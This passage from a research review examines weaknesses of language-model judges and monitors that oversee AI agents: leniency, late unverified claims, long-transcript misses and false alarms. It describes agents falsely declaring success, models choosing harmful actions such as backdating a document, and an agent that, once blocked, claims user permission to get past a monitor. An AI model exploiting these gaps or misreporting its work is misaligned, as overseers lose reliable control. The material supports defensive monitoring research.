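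The second experiment comes closest to judging. An executive who had made the first investment alone proposed a plan for the next $20 million, and o4-mini advised on it. After a failure, o4-mini backed reinvesting in the same division in none of 500 trials, but it also rejected 87.4% of the sensible plans, which moved the money to the other division. After a success, it backed continuing in 5.6% of trials and moving the money away in 85.8%, although it had favoured successful divisions in the first experiment. The prompt or the coding of the answers may be at fault, so this is weak evidence that a judge resists escalation.

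Escalation did appear in the other two experiments, where o4-mini was choosing rather than judging. In one, two o4-mini agents exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one of them had the final say and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. These figures need checking, because Barkett and colleagues also report the same two figures as the average share of the money one division received under each arrangement, with an overall average of 48.7%. Two groups of almost equal size with those averages would average about 73% overall.

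In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive held stock options tied to that division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. o4-mini gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But the model had made no earlier choice itself, and the stock options gave its character a financial reason to favour the division. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split rather than with a version of the story without these pressures.

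An older and broader survey found little escalation in GPT-4o. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of management decisions that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation and 0.60 for anchoring, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no bias.

### Harmful actions already in the record

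In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested how earlier bad actions affect an agent's next choice. Seventeen models read 100 short scenarios in which the agent had already taken three harmful actions. In one, the agent had asked for leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan its studying. The model then chose one of four next actions. Two stopped the misconduct, for example by notifying the instructor, and two continued or worsened it.

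Given the record and a neutral instruction to pick an action, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful one. When Rodríguez Salgado added one sentence telling the models to stay consistent with the strategy in the record, the same four chose a harmful action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. In a scenario about a student who had discarded inconvenient survey responses, nine of the seventeen models went further than the record required and chose to backdate a document so that the exclusions would look planned.

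The sentence had this effect only when the record included harmful actions. When all three earlier actions were safe, no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. Models differed in how many harmful actions it took to change their behavior. With one harmful action after two safe ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 44% of scenarios, and GPT-5.5 did so in at most 3%. With two harmful actions, GPT-5.5's rate was 76%.

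Smaller models were less affected. With three harmful actions and the added sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose harmfully in 14% of scenarios and GPT-5.4 nano in 7%. This reverses the pattern in the experiment on recorded refund decisions, where the cheaper models followed the record and the larger ones mostly resisted it. One possible reason is that the prompt here *ordered* the model to be consistent, and larger models may follow such orders more closely.

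Eleven of the seventeen models chose at least some harmful actions without the sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 76% of scenarios, or 47% when Rodríguez Salgado shuffled the order of the options. It's unclear whether the harmful record caused this, because the safe records appeared only with the added sentence. The percentages are also somewhat unstable, since Claude Opus 4.7 chose harmfully in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment but in about 70% when a second experiment repeated what seems to be the same condition. All the models ran with reasoning switched off where the provider allowed it.

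These models chose actions rather than judging them, but the results matter for judges in two ways. First, if an agent behaves worse after its first bad actions, the later part of a run will contain more harmful steps, and a monitor with a constant catch rate will miss more of them. Second, a developer who wants even-handed grading might tell a judge to stay consistent with its earlier verdicts. That instruction resembles the sentence in this experiment, and it could lead the judge to repeat a mistaken approval. Rodríguez Salgado did not test judges, so the second concern is only a plausible guess.

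### Approval near the end of a task

Barkett and colleagues list nearness to completion among the reasons researchers have given for escalation in people. A language model judge might have a similar weakness. *Completion bias* means accepting a step more readily, on the same evidence, because the task is nearly finished. A monitor with this bias might block a risky command at the start of a task but allow it when only one step remains, because blocking it would waste the work so far.

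An experimenter could test for completion bias by showing a judge the same step twice, with the same eight steps before it, labelled "step 9 of 10" in one trial and "step 9 of 40" in the other. Both labels fit the record, whereas "step 2 of 10" would contradict it because step 2 cannot have eight earlier steps.

As in the direct test described earlier, each step must also be equally sound or unsound whenever it occurs. Deleting temporary files, for instance, is normal at the end of a task but may be a mistake in the middle, so a judge would be right to treat the two labels differently. Completion bias would lower both the catch rate and the false rejection rate near the end.

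None of the experiments in this section makes that comparison. In the ratings of mathematics solutions described earlier, GPT-5-mini became harsher toward the end and was harshest on lines that restated the final answer, which suggests the opposite of a completion bias. But the late steps also differed in content from the early ones, so a small completion bias could have gone unnoticed.

### Unfinished work accepted as finished

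Judges often mark an agent's unfinished task as complete. This error differs from completion bias because it concerns the task as a whole, and a judge can make it without holding late steps to a lower standard than early ones.

The best evidence comes from *OSReward*, in which 27 judges each assessed 1,019 finished runs by computer-use agents, giving one verdict per run. Human annotators had established which runs succeeded. Two-thirds of the judges' errors were accepting an incomplete task, which was also every judge's most common error. The pattern varied among judges. The runs included a hard subset of 284, mostly ones on which the annotators had first disagreed.

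| Judge | Catch rate, all runs | False rejection rate, all runs | Catch rate, hard runs | False rejection rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 69.7% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.2% | 19.1% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.8% | 3.4% | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 46.3% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

On the hard set of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 missed more failures but also rejected more successes, so it had become worse at telling the two apart, not more lenient. Qwen3-VL-30B was extremely lenient and accepted nearly everything. Gemini 3 Flash was lenient on both sets and was also worse at telling successes from failures on the hard one.

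*OSReward* attributes the false acceptances to the judges' trust in the agent's account. Many of the hard failures end with the agent declaring success. Each judge normally saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions for every step. Removing all of that text changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%, fewer than the 6% to 9% that changed when the same judge ran again on the same input with some randomness.

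This shows that judges rely on the text, but not that the agent's claims of success mislead them. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without the text, so most of what the judges took from it was useful. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Testing whether a closing claim fools judges would require deleting or reversing only that claim.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OmniStepBench* that judges sometimes gave credit for work that had not been done. They ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, 9,218 runs in total, and used a language model to score the tasks that a program could not fully check. Fixed rules then picked out suspicious positive scores, and a second model compared each one with the record of the run and the files the agent had produced. It found 143 scores with no support in the evidence. Typical cases were points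 for an empty output or for a run without a required file.

In 86 of the 143 cases, the agent was stuck in what Liu and colleagues call a deadlock loop. In another 20, the judge credited tool calls that were not real. Of the 42 models, the 12 that ran on the researchers' own hardware accounted for 124 cases, so the total reflects weak agents as much as it reflects the judge. The audit looked only at positive scores, so it would have missed any good runs that the judge wrongly scored zero, and it can't show that the judge erred mainly toward generosity.

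The judges in both studies saw only finished runs, so neither study can show whether judges grow more lenient during a task. But a monitor that reads an agent's running commentary may have the same weakness, and an agent makes more claims about finished work as a task goes on.

### The same claim in a second message

An agent may also make claims that the judge cannot check, such as that the user has approved a purchase. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Follow-Up Effect*, tested whether an unverified claim influences a model more when it arrives in a separate, later message. Several of them had also worked on the experiment with recorded refund decisions. In a similar setting, a language model approves or denies routine requests, such as insurance claims, by applying written criteria to a sheet of verified facts. The prompt labels everything the customer writes as unverified.

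The researchers used 130 requests that clearly fail the criteria because one required item is missing. In one, a customer claims for a stand mixer and twelve plates that broke when a kitchen cabinet fell. The criteria require proof of ownership or value, and the fact sheet shows none on file. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning on, denied the claim. The customer replied that a copy of the store receipt was attached, though nothing was, and the model approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt." When the same message was the only note on a fresh copy of the claim, the model denied it and pointed out that the receipt was unverified.

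Yao and colleagues repeated this comparison with four models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for seven settings in total. In each setting, they took the requests that the model had denied at first and sent an invented fact that supplied the missing information, so every approval in the table is a mistake. They kept the wording of the fact the same but presented it in four ways: after the denial, after a scripted reply that said only "Noted.", as a second note inside the original request, or as the only note on a fresh request.

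| Model | After a denial | After "Noted." | Second note in the request | Only note on a fresh request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.4% | 74.5% | 52.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | 14.3% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.6% | 62.1% | 46.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 44.0% | 28.4% | 18.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 22.4% | 13.8% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
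| Seed 2.0 Mini | 80.3% | 43.1% | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Seed 2.0 Mini, reasoning | 95.3% | 94.4% | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In all seven settings, the models approved a claim 14 to 49 percentage points more often when it followed up on a denial than when it came with a fresh request. GPT-6.1 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, approved nothing. This result slightly overstates Sol's strictness, because the researchers kept only requests that Sol and another model had both judged to clearly deserve denial.

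The models appear to have changed their decisions because they received a new claim, rather than because a customer challenged them. They approved the claim at least as often when there was no decision to challenge, because the earlier scripted reply had only promised to consider further information. Polite requests to reconsider and emotional appeals, sent after a denial, succeeded at most 1.9% of the time.

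The comparison between "Noted." and a second note in the request best isolates the effect of the separate message, since neither condition involves a denial or a request to decide again. The separate message led to more approvals in six of the seven settings, by 5 to 43 points. When Yao and colleagues ran both conditions again, they reproduced the gap in four settings, with differences of 4.3 to 47.7 points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the differences were 6.9 points without reasoning and 1.3 with it, neither statistically significant.

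The prompt also labeled the two versions of the claim differently, calling the separate message a "reply" and the second note an "additional note." When both had the same label, a clear gap remained in three settings: 21.2 points for DeepSeek and 21.4 for Luna, both without reasoning, and 40.7 for Seed with reasoning. The cause differed between DeepSeek and Seed. When the claim came as a second user message with no reply from the reviewer in between, DeepSeek's gap disappeared, while Seed's fell to 30.4 points.

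This may happen because a model takes the customer's latest message as an update to the company's records. To test this, the researchers added a line stating that someone had checked the records again after that message and found them unchanged. With the line added, the gap between "Noted." and the second note was no longer significant except in Seed with reasoning, where it was still 35.5 points. DeepSeek without reasoning approved 7.1% of follow-ups to a denial, down from 85.4%. But the line also cut Luna's approvals of fresh requests from 19.6% to 1.3%, so it must have done more than correct the impression that the customer's message was newer than the records. It probably also reminded the models to rely on the records.

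Telling the models that everything the customer writes is unverified had a similar effect. It lowered approvals of follow-ups to a denial to 5.2% or less for DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku, but Seed still approved 58.7% without reasoning and 40.7% with it. Despite the instruction, DeepSeek without reasoning approved 45.3% of claims when the reviewer had promised to consider further information. The instruction lowered Haiku's approval rate even when the fact sheet confirmed the missing item, from 86.2% to 76.7% without reasoning and from 93.1% to 86.2% with it.

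Further messages almost never led to approval. DeepSeek with reasoning and both versions of Haiku still denied 471 requests after the follow-up, and the researchers responded to each denial with a third and a fourth message. They got one approval in 782 calls. This is partly because the requests easiest to approve had already been approved, but a judge that grew more lenient with each message would have approved more than one.

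The follow-up effect is therefore not a gradual increase in leniency, but it could still produce weak decisions late in a task, because a monitor's instructions and trusted records usually come at the start and an agent's claims come later. After a block at step 12, an agent could report at step 13 that the user had now given permission. We don't know whether monitors would accept such a report, because the reviewers in this study had no tools and no long transcript. A monitor also receives the agent's claim as part of a record rather than as a message from a customer.

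### Challenges after a verdict

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) did find judges that changed their verdicts without new facts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better of two answers for 100 prompts, which gave 200 verdicts. Repeating the question changed two verdicts, and asking the judges in neutral terms to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected, by expressing doubt, citing experts who disagreed or giving reasons. This reversed 49% of verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge cited experts.

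If every challenge opposes the judge's verdict, it is impossible to tell whether changed verdicts reflect persuasion or general instability. In a second run, Dutta and Moharir therefore chose the answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported it. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts but were no more likely to end up with the recommended answer. Their verdicts matched it 51.3% of the time after neutral reconsideration and 49.4% after a challenge. These figures imply that about 9% of all verdicts moved toward the recommended answer and about 11% moved away from it.

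The challenges in the second run thus made the judges' verdicts less stable without moving them in a particular direction. By the same calculation, a challenge that opposed the verdict reversed it only about 18% of the time, compared with 49% in the first run. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the higher figure may depend on details of the first run.

Repeated challenges did not have a cumulative effect. In one sequence, 10.2% of 59 verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after an appeal to experts, and 18.6% after an argument from evidence. Many judges had returned to their first choice by the end. Because each challenge was different, the sequence mainly shows that appeals to experts are the most disruptive.

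These reversals are not leniency, because a judge that must choose between two answers has no acceptance threshold to lower. But they did make the verdicts worse, since 64% of the first run's reversals with available human preferences moved away from the answer people preferred. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are now old models, and most of the newer ones in the follow-up study hardly changed their verdicts without a new claim.

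### Higher scores after revision

Work that comes back to be judged again often gets a higher score. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated the review of research papers. The current version uses GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers. Each reviewer scored papers from 1 to 10. A language model then used the reviews to revise the papers that averaged below 6, and the reviewers scored the new versions.

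After one revision, the average score of human-written papers rose by 0.26 to 0.30 points, depending on the reviewer, and the average for papers written by a language model rose by 0.27 to 0.43. The papers may have improved, or the reviewers may have been easier to satisfy the second time. Greater leniency is unlikely in its simplest form, because the reviewers began each round by assessing the manuscript on its content alone, with no record of having rejected it before. In the experiment on earlier grades, judges who did see a previous failing score became stricter.

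For 22 papers, Li and colleagues listed the complaints that no longer appeared in the reviews of the revised version. A rewrite could have resolved 174 of these complaints, and the revisions had addressed 81 of them (47%). The rest disappeared without a fix, as did 56 complaints that no rewrite could resolve, such as requests for new baselines. This doesn't prove that the reviewers had become more lenient, because a reviewer that raises different points each time would also drop many of its earlier complaints.

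Style seems to account for part of the rise. When a language model rewrote 40% of a set of human-written papers without changing their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from a full revision, though the two figures come from different sets of papers.

Scores for papers on the risks and limitations of language models did not keep rising over further rounds. Over five revisions, GPT-5.5's average fell from 5.00 to 4.75 and DeepSeek's from 5.60 to 5.15, while Gemini's rose from 5.70 to 6.10 and then fell to 5.75. Selection also affects this result, since papers that reached the pass mark left the simulation and the group consists mostly of papers that never reached it.

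Selection also inflates the rise after the first revision. The revised human-written papers were ones that all three reviewers had scored below 6, and some of them will have scored that low partly by chance. These would tend to score higher on a second reading even without any revision. Having the reviewers score the unrevised papers again would show how much of the gain is due to chance, and how many complaints disappear without any changes to the paper.

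## Missed faults and false alarms in long transcripts

A monitor may miss more faults late in a task because they are harder to find, even if it is as willing to reject as before. Suppose a user tells an agent at step 4 to spend no more than $200 on a hotel, and at step 60 the agent books a room for $240. The booking looks normal on its own. To reject it, the monitor has to find the limit among sixty steps of searches and messages and connect it with the price. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns agents that handle customer transactions, similarly separates the defects that judges miss into those visible in a single turn and those that depend on information from several turns.

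A late step can also be wrong only because an earlier step was wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by tool-using agents as correct, neutral or wrong. Once an agent made a mistake, the annotators marked every later step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected it. A judge that overlooked the original mistake will probably accept those later steps too. The language models Fan and colleagues tested leaned toward calling steps correct overall, but we can't tell from that whether they grew more lenient as a run went on.

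A simple model shows how a failure to find evidence differs from leniency. Suppose that when a judge doesn't find the evidence against a faulty step, it treats the step like a sound one. Then

catch rate = f × C + (1 − f) × R

where f is the share of faults for which it finds the evidence, C is its catch rate on those faults, and R is its false rejection rate. Take a judge with C at 90% and R at 10%. If it always finds the evidence, it catches 90% of faults. If it finds the evidence only half the time, it catches 50%, but it still rejects 10% of sound steps. Leniency would have lowered both rates.

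The formulas for d′ and c would be partly misleading for this judge. Its d′ falls from 2.56 to 1.28, as it should, but c also rises from 0 to 0.64, which looks like a shift toward acceptance. The formulas assume that every fault gives the judge roughly the same amount of evidence, and here half of the faults give it none. It is therefore safer to look at the two rates before converting them to d′ and c.

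A high catch rate can mislead when the judge also flags sound runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs by a customer-support agent and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. In four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, the reply stayed the same, so the judge could not see the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When the same model read the full record, normally six steps long, with an instruction to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 sound runs. A smaller model with the same instruction flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all of the sound ones.

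### Plans that differ in one action

Han and colleagues used matched pairs of this kind, a method they call "twin-prefix", to test how many planned actions a monitor should review at once. They started with a correct plan, such as the steps for handling a customer's order in an online shop, and picked one action that changes a record. They kept that action in one twin and replaced it in the other with a wrong one, such as exchanging an item for a variant the customer had not requested. They first ran each wrong action on a copy of the database to confirm that the software would accept it, so an automatic validity check would not have stopped it.

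The monitor reviewed the chosen action alone or together with the one, two, four or seven planned actions before it. The chosen action always came last, and the monitor judged each twin in a separate call. Rejecting the twin with the wrong action counts as a catch, and rejecting the other counts as a false rejection, so a monitor that rejects both gains nothing in J. The instructions also required the monitor to name a specific fault, to discourage needless rejections.

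The test covered six models in two settings, the online shop and AppWorld, a simulated environment where agents work across several apps. These are the shop results for two of the models.

| Actions reviewed | Llama 3.3 70B: catch rate | False rejection rate | J | Claude Opus 4.8: catch rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.95 |
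| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

Llama's catch rate rose steadily as the window grew, but with eight actions to review, it also rejected 29 of the 31 correct plans. Between two and eight actions, its d′ fell from 1.69 to 0.37, meaning it got worse at telling wrong actions from correct ones, and its c went from about 0 to −1.70, meaning it also became much stricter. For all six models in both settings, J was highest at one or two actions.

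Llama did better with two actions than with one because it often rejected single actions for mismatches that did not exist. In one case it rejected an exchange even though the requested and proposed items were identical. Including one earlier action removed many of these errors.

Han and colleagues also asked the monitors for a probability of error from 0 to 100, to test whether a different cut-off would restore accuracy on long windows. It would not in the shop, where the chance that a wrong action scored higher than a correct one fell from 0.99 to 0.79 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.97 to 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Sol as windows grew from two actions to eight. In AppWorld, five of the six models showed no clear change over that range, so their extra rejections there may come mostly from a stricter threshold. Some of them had already become worse at telling wrong actions from correct ones between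 one action and two, where GPT-5.6 Sol's figure fell from 0.90 to 0.78.

The catch rates in the table are also a best case for long windows, because the wrong action always came last. When Han and colleagues put it fourth in a window of eight actions, Llama's catch rate fell from 97% to 88%, and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 100% to 24%. Qwen rejected every correct plan of eight actions, so the 24% presumably counts only rejections that would have stopped the plan before the wrong action ran.

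### The missing results

The experiment's main limit is that a longer window also gave the monitor less information. When the monitor reviewed one action, it could read the results of all the earlier ones, but when it reviewed eight, the first seven had not run yet and had no results to read. The median prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens with one action to 3,264 with eight, so the experiment does not test longer transcripts. The monitor could also have rejected sound plans because it lacked the results needed to check them.

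The monitors' explanations are consistent with this. In the shop, Llama cited missing or insufficient evidence for about 26% of its false rejections in windows of one or two actions, and 59% in windows of five or eight. When Han and colleagues let Llama defer a decision, it deferred on 19 of the 31 correct eight-action plans and cited a missing observation for 18 of them. But it still separated wrong plans from correct ones poorly when it chose to decide.

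Han and colleagues then ran the correct plan and gave Llama the missing results for every action except the last. With eight actions in the shop, the false rejection rate fell from 93.5% to 29.0% and the catch rate from 97.0% to 78.0%, so J rose from 0.04 to 0.49. The missing results therefore caused most of the apparent failure of long windows in the shop. In AppWorld, the same change removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections and raised J at eight actions from 0.19 to 0.35. This may be because 44% of the results there were empty, so adding them gave the monitor less information.

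Text length alone had little effect, at least in prompts of about 5,000 tokens. Adding meaningless filler to the eight-action prompts to bring them back to the length of the one-action prompts left the false rejection rate at 96.8%.

A deployed monitor can't read the results of actions that haven't happened, so any system that reviews plans in batches faces this problem, though it is probably less severe than the table suggests. When Llama reviewed correct plans that an agent had written itself, its false rejection rate rose from 9% for one action to 29% for three, and was still 28% for eight. Training on examples of every length can also help. After such training, Qwen2.5-14B had a J of 0.63 with eight actions, close to its 0.69 with one. When it was trained only on one-action and two-action examples, its J with eight actions was 0.04.

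Each verdict came from a new call, and for a given pair, every window ended at the same point in the task, so none of this involves a monitor partway through a series of decisions. The experiment shows how much of a transcript to include in one review, and any change in the verdicts was toward strictness.

### Alerts that come in time

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors that follow a coding agent step by step, which is closer to the situation in question. At some point in each harmful run, the agent begins to do something it should not, such as copying secret data to an outside server. The researchers measured whether the monitor's first alert came in time to help:

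early intervention rate = runs with the first alert at the first harmful step or up to three steps later ÷ all harmful runs with an alert

An alert before the first harmful step earns no credit, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The early intervention rate excludes harmful runs with no alert. If a monitor raises an alert in 80 of 100 harmful runs, and 56 of those alerts come in time, its rate is 0.70, but it has intervened in time in only 56% of the harmful runs.

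The early intervention rate shows when a monitor seems good only because it raises so many alerts. A set of 847 text-matching rules raised an alert in 86% of harmful runs, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, about what random timing would give. Its first alert came five steps before the harm began, on average, and it flagged 78% of sound runs. GPT-4.1-mini, reading each step with the five before it, raised an alert in 95% of harmful runs and 5.6% of sound ones, with an early intervention rate of 0.89.

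Felicia and colleagues studied the effect of length using a larger set of 1,278 runs, on which GPT-4.1-mini did much worse. It raised an alert in 62% of the harmful runs and 36% of the sound ones. Its early intervention rate was 0.71 in runs of 3 to 8 steps, 0.59 in runs of 9 to 14, and 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20.

A judge with a fixed standard would show some of this fall, because a longer run has more steps in which an alert can come late. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of raising an alert at each step from the first harmful one onward. If only four steps remain, counting the harmful one, the rate is 1 because every alert comes in time. If 15 steps remain, the rate is 0.61.

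False alarms can also lower the rate. It was 0.68 when the harm began in the first quarter of a run, 0.59 in the middle half and 0.49 in the last quarter. Felicia and colleagues suggest that a late harmful step is harder to recognise because fewer steps remain to distinguish it from legitimate work. But these runs had at most 20 steps, so when the harm began in the last quarter, almost any alert after that point was in time. A rate of 0.49 therefore means that about half of the alerts in those runs came before the harm. Across all runs, at most 9% of alerts can have come early, since the rate rose to 0.91 when ten steps were allowed instead of three. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the early alerts were in runs where the harm began late. Such runs have the most sound steps before the harm, and a false alarm can occur at any of them.

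A judge's early intervention rate could fall because the judge became lenient and reacted late, or because it became strict and reacted too soon. False alarm rates for each transcript length would help distinguish these cases, but Felicia and colleagues report only the overall rate.

They also varied how many earlier steps GPT-4.1-mini could see. The early intervention rate was 0.52 with none, 0.56 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.55 with all of them. They conclude that irrelevant early steps distract the judge. That is plausible, but each figure is based on fewer than 400 detected runs, so the four-point gap between five steps and all of them could be chance. The share of harmful runs with an alert stayed between 58% and 62%.

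### Suspicion scores and the ledger method

*Paranoid Monitors* tests judges on much longer transcripts. Each judge reads a whole transcript and gives it a single suspicion score from 1 to 5. The agent in the transcripts must work out from a user's emails how much she owes her friends, and then pay them. The researchers added email and file searches to lengthen the transcripts, some to more than 50,000 tokens. In the malicious transcripts, the agent pays a misspelt address, pays the wrong person, splits a forbidden transfer into smaller ones, or spends from a category that the user had ruled out. Each malicious transcript has a harmless counterpart without the violation.

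The main measure is the *suspicion gap*:

suspicion gap = average score of malicious transcripts − average score of harmless transcripts

If malicious transcripts average 3.5 and harmless ones 2.0, the gap is 1.5. A gap of zero means the average scores do not separate the two groups. This can happen because the judge rates every transcript as suspicious or because it rates none as suspicious, so the gap has to be read together with the two averages. A judge that became more lenient by taking a point off every score would have the same gap.

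The reversal described earlier, in which harmless transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens scored higher than malicious ones, comes from the paper's summary. It would make the gap between malicious and harmless scores negative, but in the detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrinks to nearly zero by 50,000 tokens. The researchers call this failure paranoia, the opposite of leniency, because the harmless transcripts received high scores.

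Their remedy, the *ledger* method, uses two calls. The first reads the full transcript and writes a short, structured record of the relevant facts, such as whom the user asked the agent to pay and whom the agent paid. The second reads only this record and gives the score. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap stayed above 1.5 for most types of violation, even beyond 50,000 tokens.

All seven Claude models in the study improved on the forbidden spending category, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest, gained little on the more complex violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to evaluate between 80% and 100% of the split-transfer transcripts, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. The neutral wording of the method's first call prevented these refusals, but it sometimes made the transfers look so ordinary that the second call gave them a low score.

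It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the split itself, because the instructions also differed. The first call had separate instructions for each type of violation, which in one version included verifying the recipient. The standard monitor received only a general request to look for suspicious behavior. It was also told that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious, which may have discouraged it from flagging a payment to the wrong friend. For three of the four violations, the first call also required a "pass" or "fail", so the model that read the long transcript had already made a judgment.

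Specific instructions can make monitors much more accurate without a ledger. In *The Oversight Gap*, monitors had to notice when a reply contained another customer's data, such as a blood type where a delivery address belonged. Telling nine models to check whether the value was the right kind for its field raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. A fairer test of the ledger would give the same specific instructions to a monitor that reads the full transcript in one call. It would also report catch and false rejection rates at a fixed cut-off, because average scores do not show how many transcripts a monitor would flag.

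### The middle of a transcript

Research from 2026 also found that frontier models detect dangerous actions less reliably in very long transcripts, and that actions in the middle are the hardest to detect. The researchers did not measure false alarms precisely enough to show whether the models' threshold for flagging an action had also changed.

An action's position in a transcript is separate from how many decisions the judge has already made. Consider an 80-step task with a harmful command at step 40. For a judge that reads the finished log, the command is in the middle of the input, and the judge makes a single decision. A monitor that reviews each step before it runs has already made 39 decisions when it reaches the command, but the command is the last thing in its input. Weakness on material in the middle of the input therefore mainly affects audits of finished logs.

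A step-by-step monitor can still miss a fault when the evidence against a new action lies further back in the input. In the hotel example, the booking at step 60 is at the end of the input, but the spending limit is back at step 4. If the user had set the limit at step 30, it would be in the middle, and the monitor would be more likely to miss the fault than at the start of the task, even with no change in its standard. Temkit's experiment, where the number of earlier verdicts made almost no difference, cannot rule this out, because its items did not depend on one another.

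*The Oversight Gap* tested a case of this kind. Its monitors compared two runs of the same request and were told to block any difference in one value, which appeared halfway through the transcript. The two monitors that did badly on long transcripts, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of sound cases the monitor approves. A monitor scores 50% if it approves everything or blocks everything, so the drop alone does not show whether the two models missed more faults or raised more false alarms.

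The four studies of length measured such different things that their results are easiest to compare side by side.

| Study | What varied | Catches | False alarms | Can we infer leniency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Planned actions per review, with fewer results visible | Rose | Rose more | No, the monitors became stricter |
| Felicia and colleagues | Length of the run | Share of alerts in time fell from 0.71 to 0.47 | Not reported by length | No, late alerts and false alarms both lower the measure |
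| *Paranoid Monitors* | Length of the transcript | No catch rate, but the suspicion gap fell to about zero | No rate, but harmless transcripts scored high | No, the monitors lost discrimination |
| *The Oversight Gap* | Number of turns | Reported only as part of average accuracy, which fell in two of seven models | Reported only as part of the same average | No, the average hides the direction |

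*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so they do not necessarily carry over from one agent to another. The paper proposes a preregistered test of trajectory length with working judges as its next step. If that test reports catch and false rejection rates separately for each length, and both fall as trajectories get longer, that would be the first good evidence that longer trajectories make judges lenient.

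## Fresh contexts, mixed order and randomized escalation

Each of these effects depends on something in the judge's input, so a developer can remove some of them without first measuring their size, though no single fix removes them all.

| Effect | What removes or reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from earlier verdicts | A new call for each item, without the earlier verdicts | Traces of blocked actions in the transcript |
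| Leniency toward the judge's own action | A new context that presents the action as material to review | Mistakes the same model makes both as author and as reviewer |
| Comparison with other items in a batch | One item per call, or a new random order for each batch | The influence on any single verdict, if the items stay in one batch |
| Trust in claims that arrive late | Instructions that the claims are unverified | Some models accept the claims anyway |
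| Evidence lost in a long transcript | A short record of the relevant facts | Facts missing from the record |
| Drift from an unknown cause | Nothing directly, though randomized escalation can measure it | The judge's threshold stays where it was |

### Review in a new session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews it in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece then received five planted errors, such as a working-day calculator that counted Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every piece three times in each of four ways.

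| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished piece | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The conversation that produced the piece | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the piece | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

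Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. Precision is the share of the faults it reported that matched a planted error, so a real fault that wasn't planted counts as a false alarm. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

The new session was significantly better only than the *second* review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and it ranked first in only one of the three runs. The paper's first version reported a clear advantage over all the alternatives. Song later excluded one same-session run after finding that 92% of its fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Including that run would make every comparison with the new session significant again, so the conclusion depends on excluding it.

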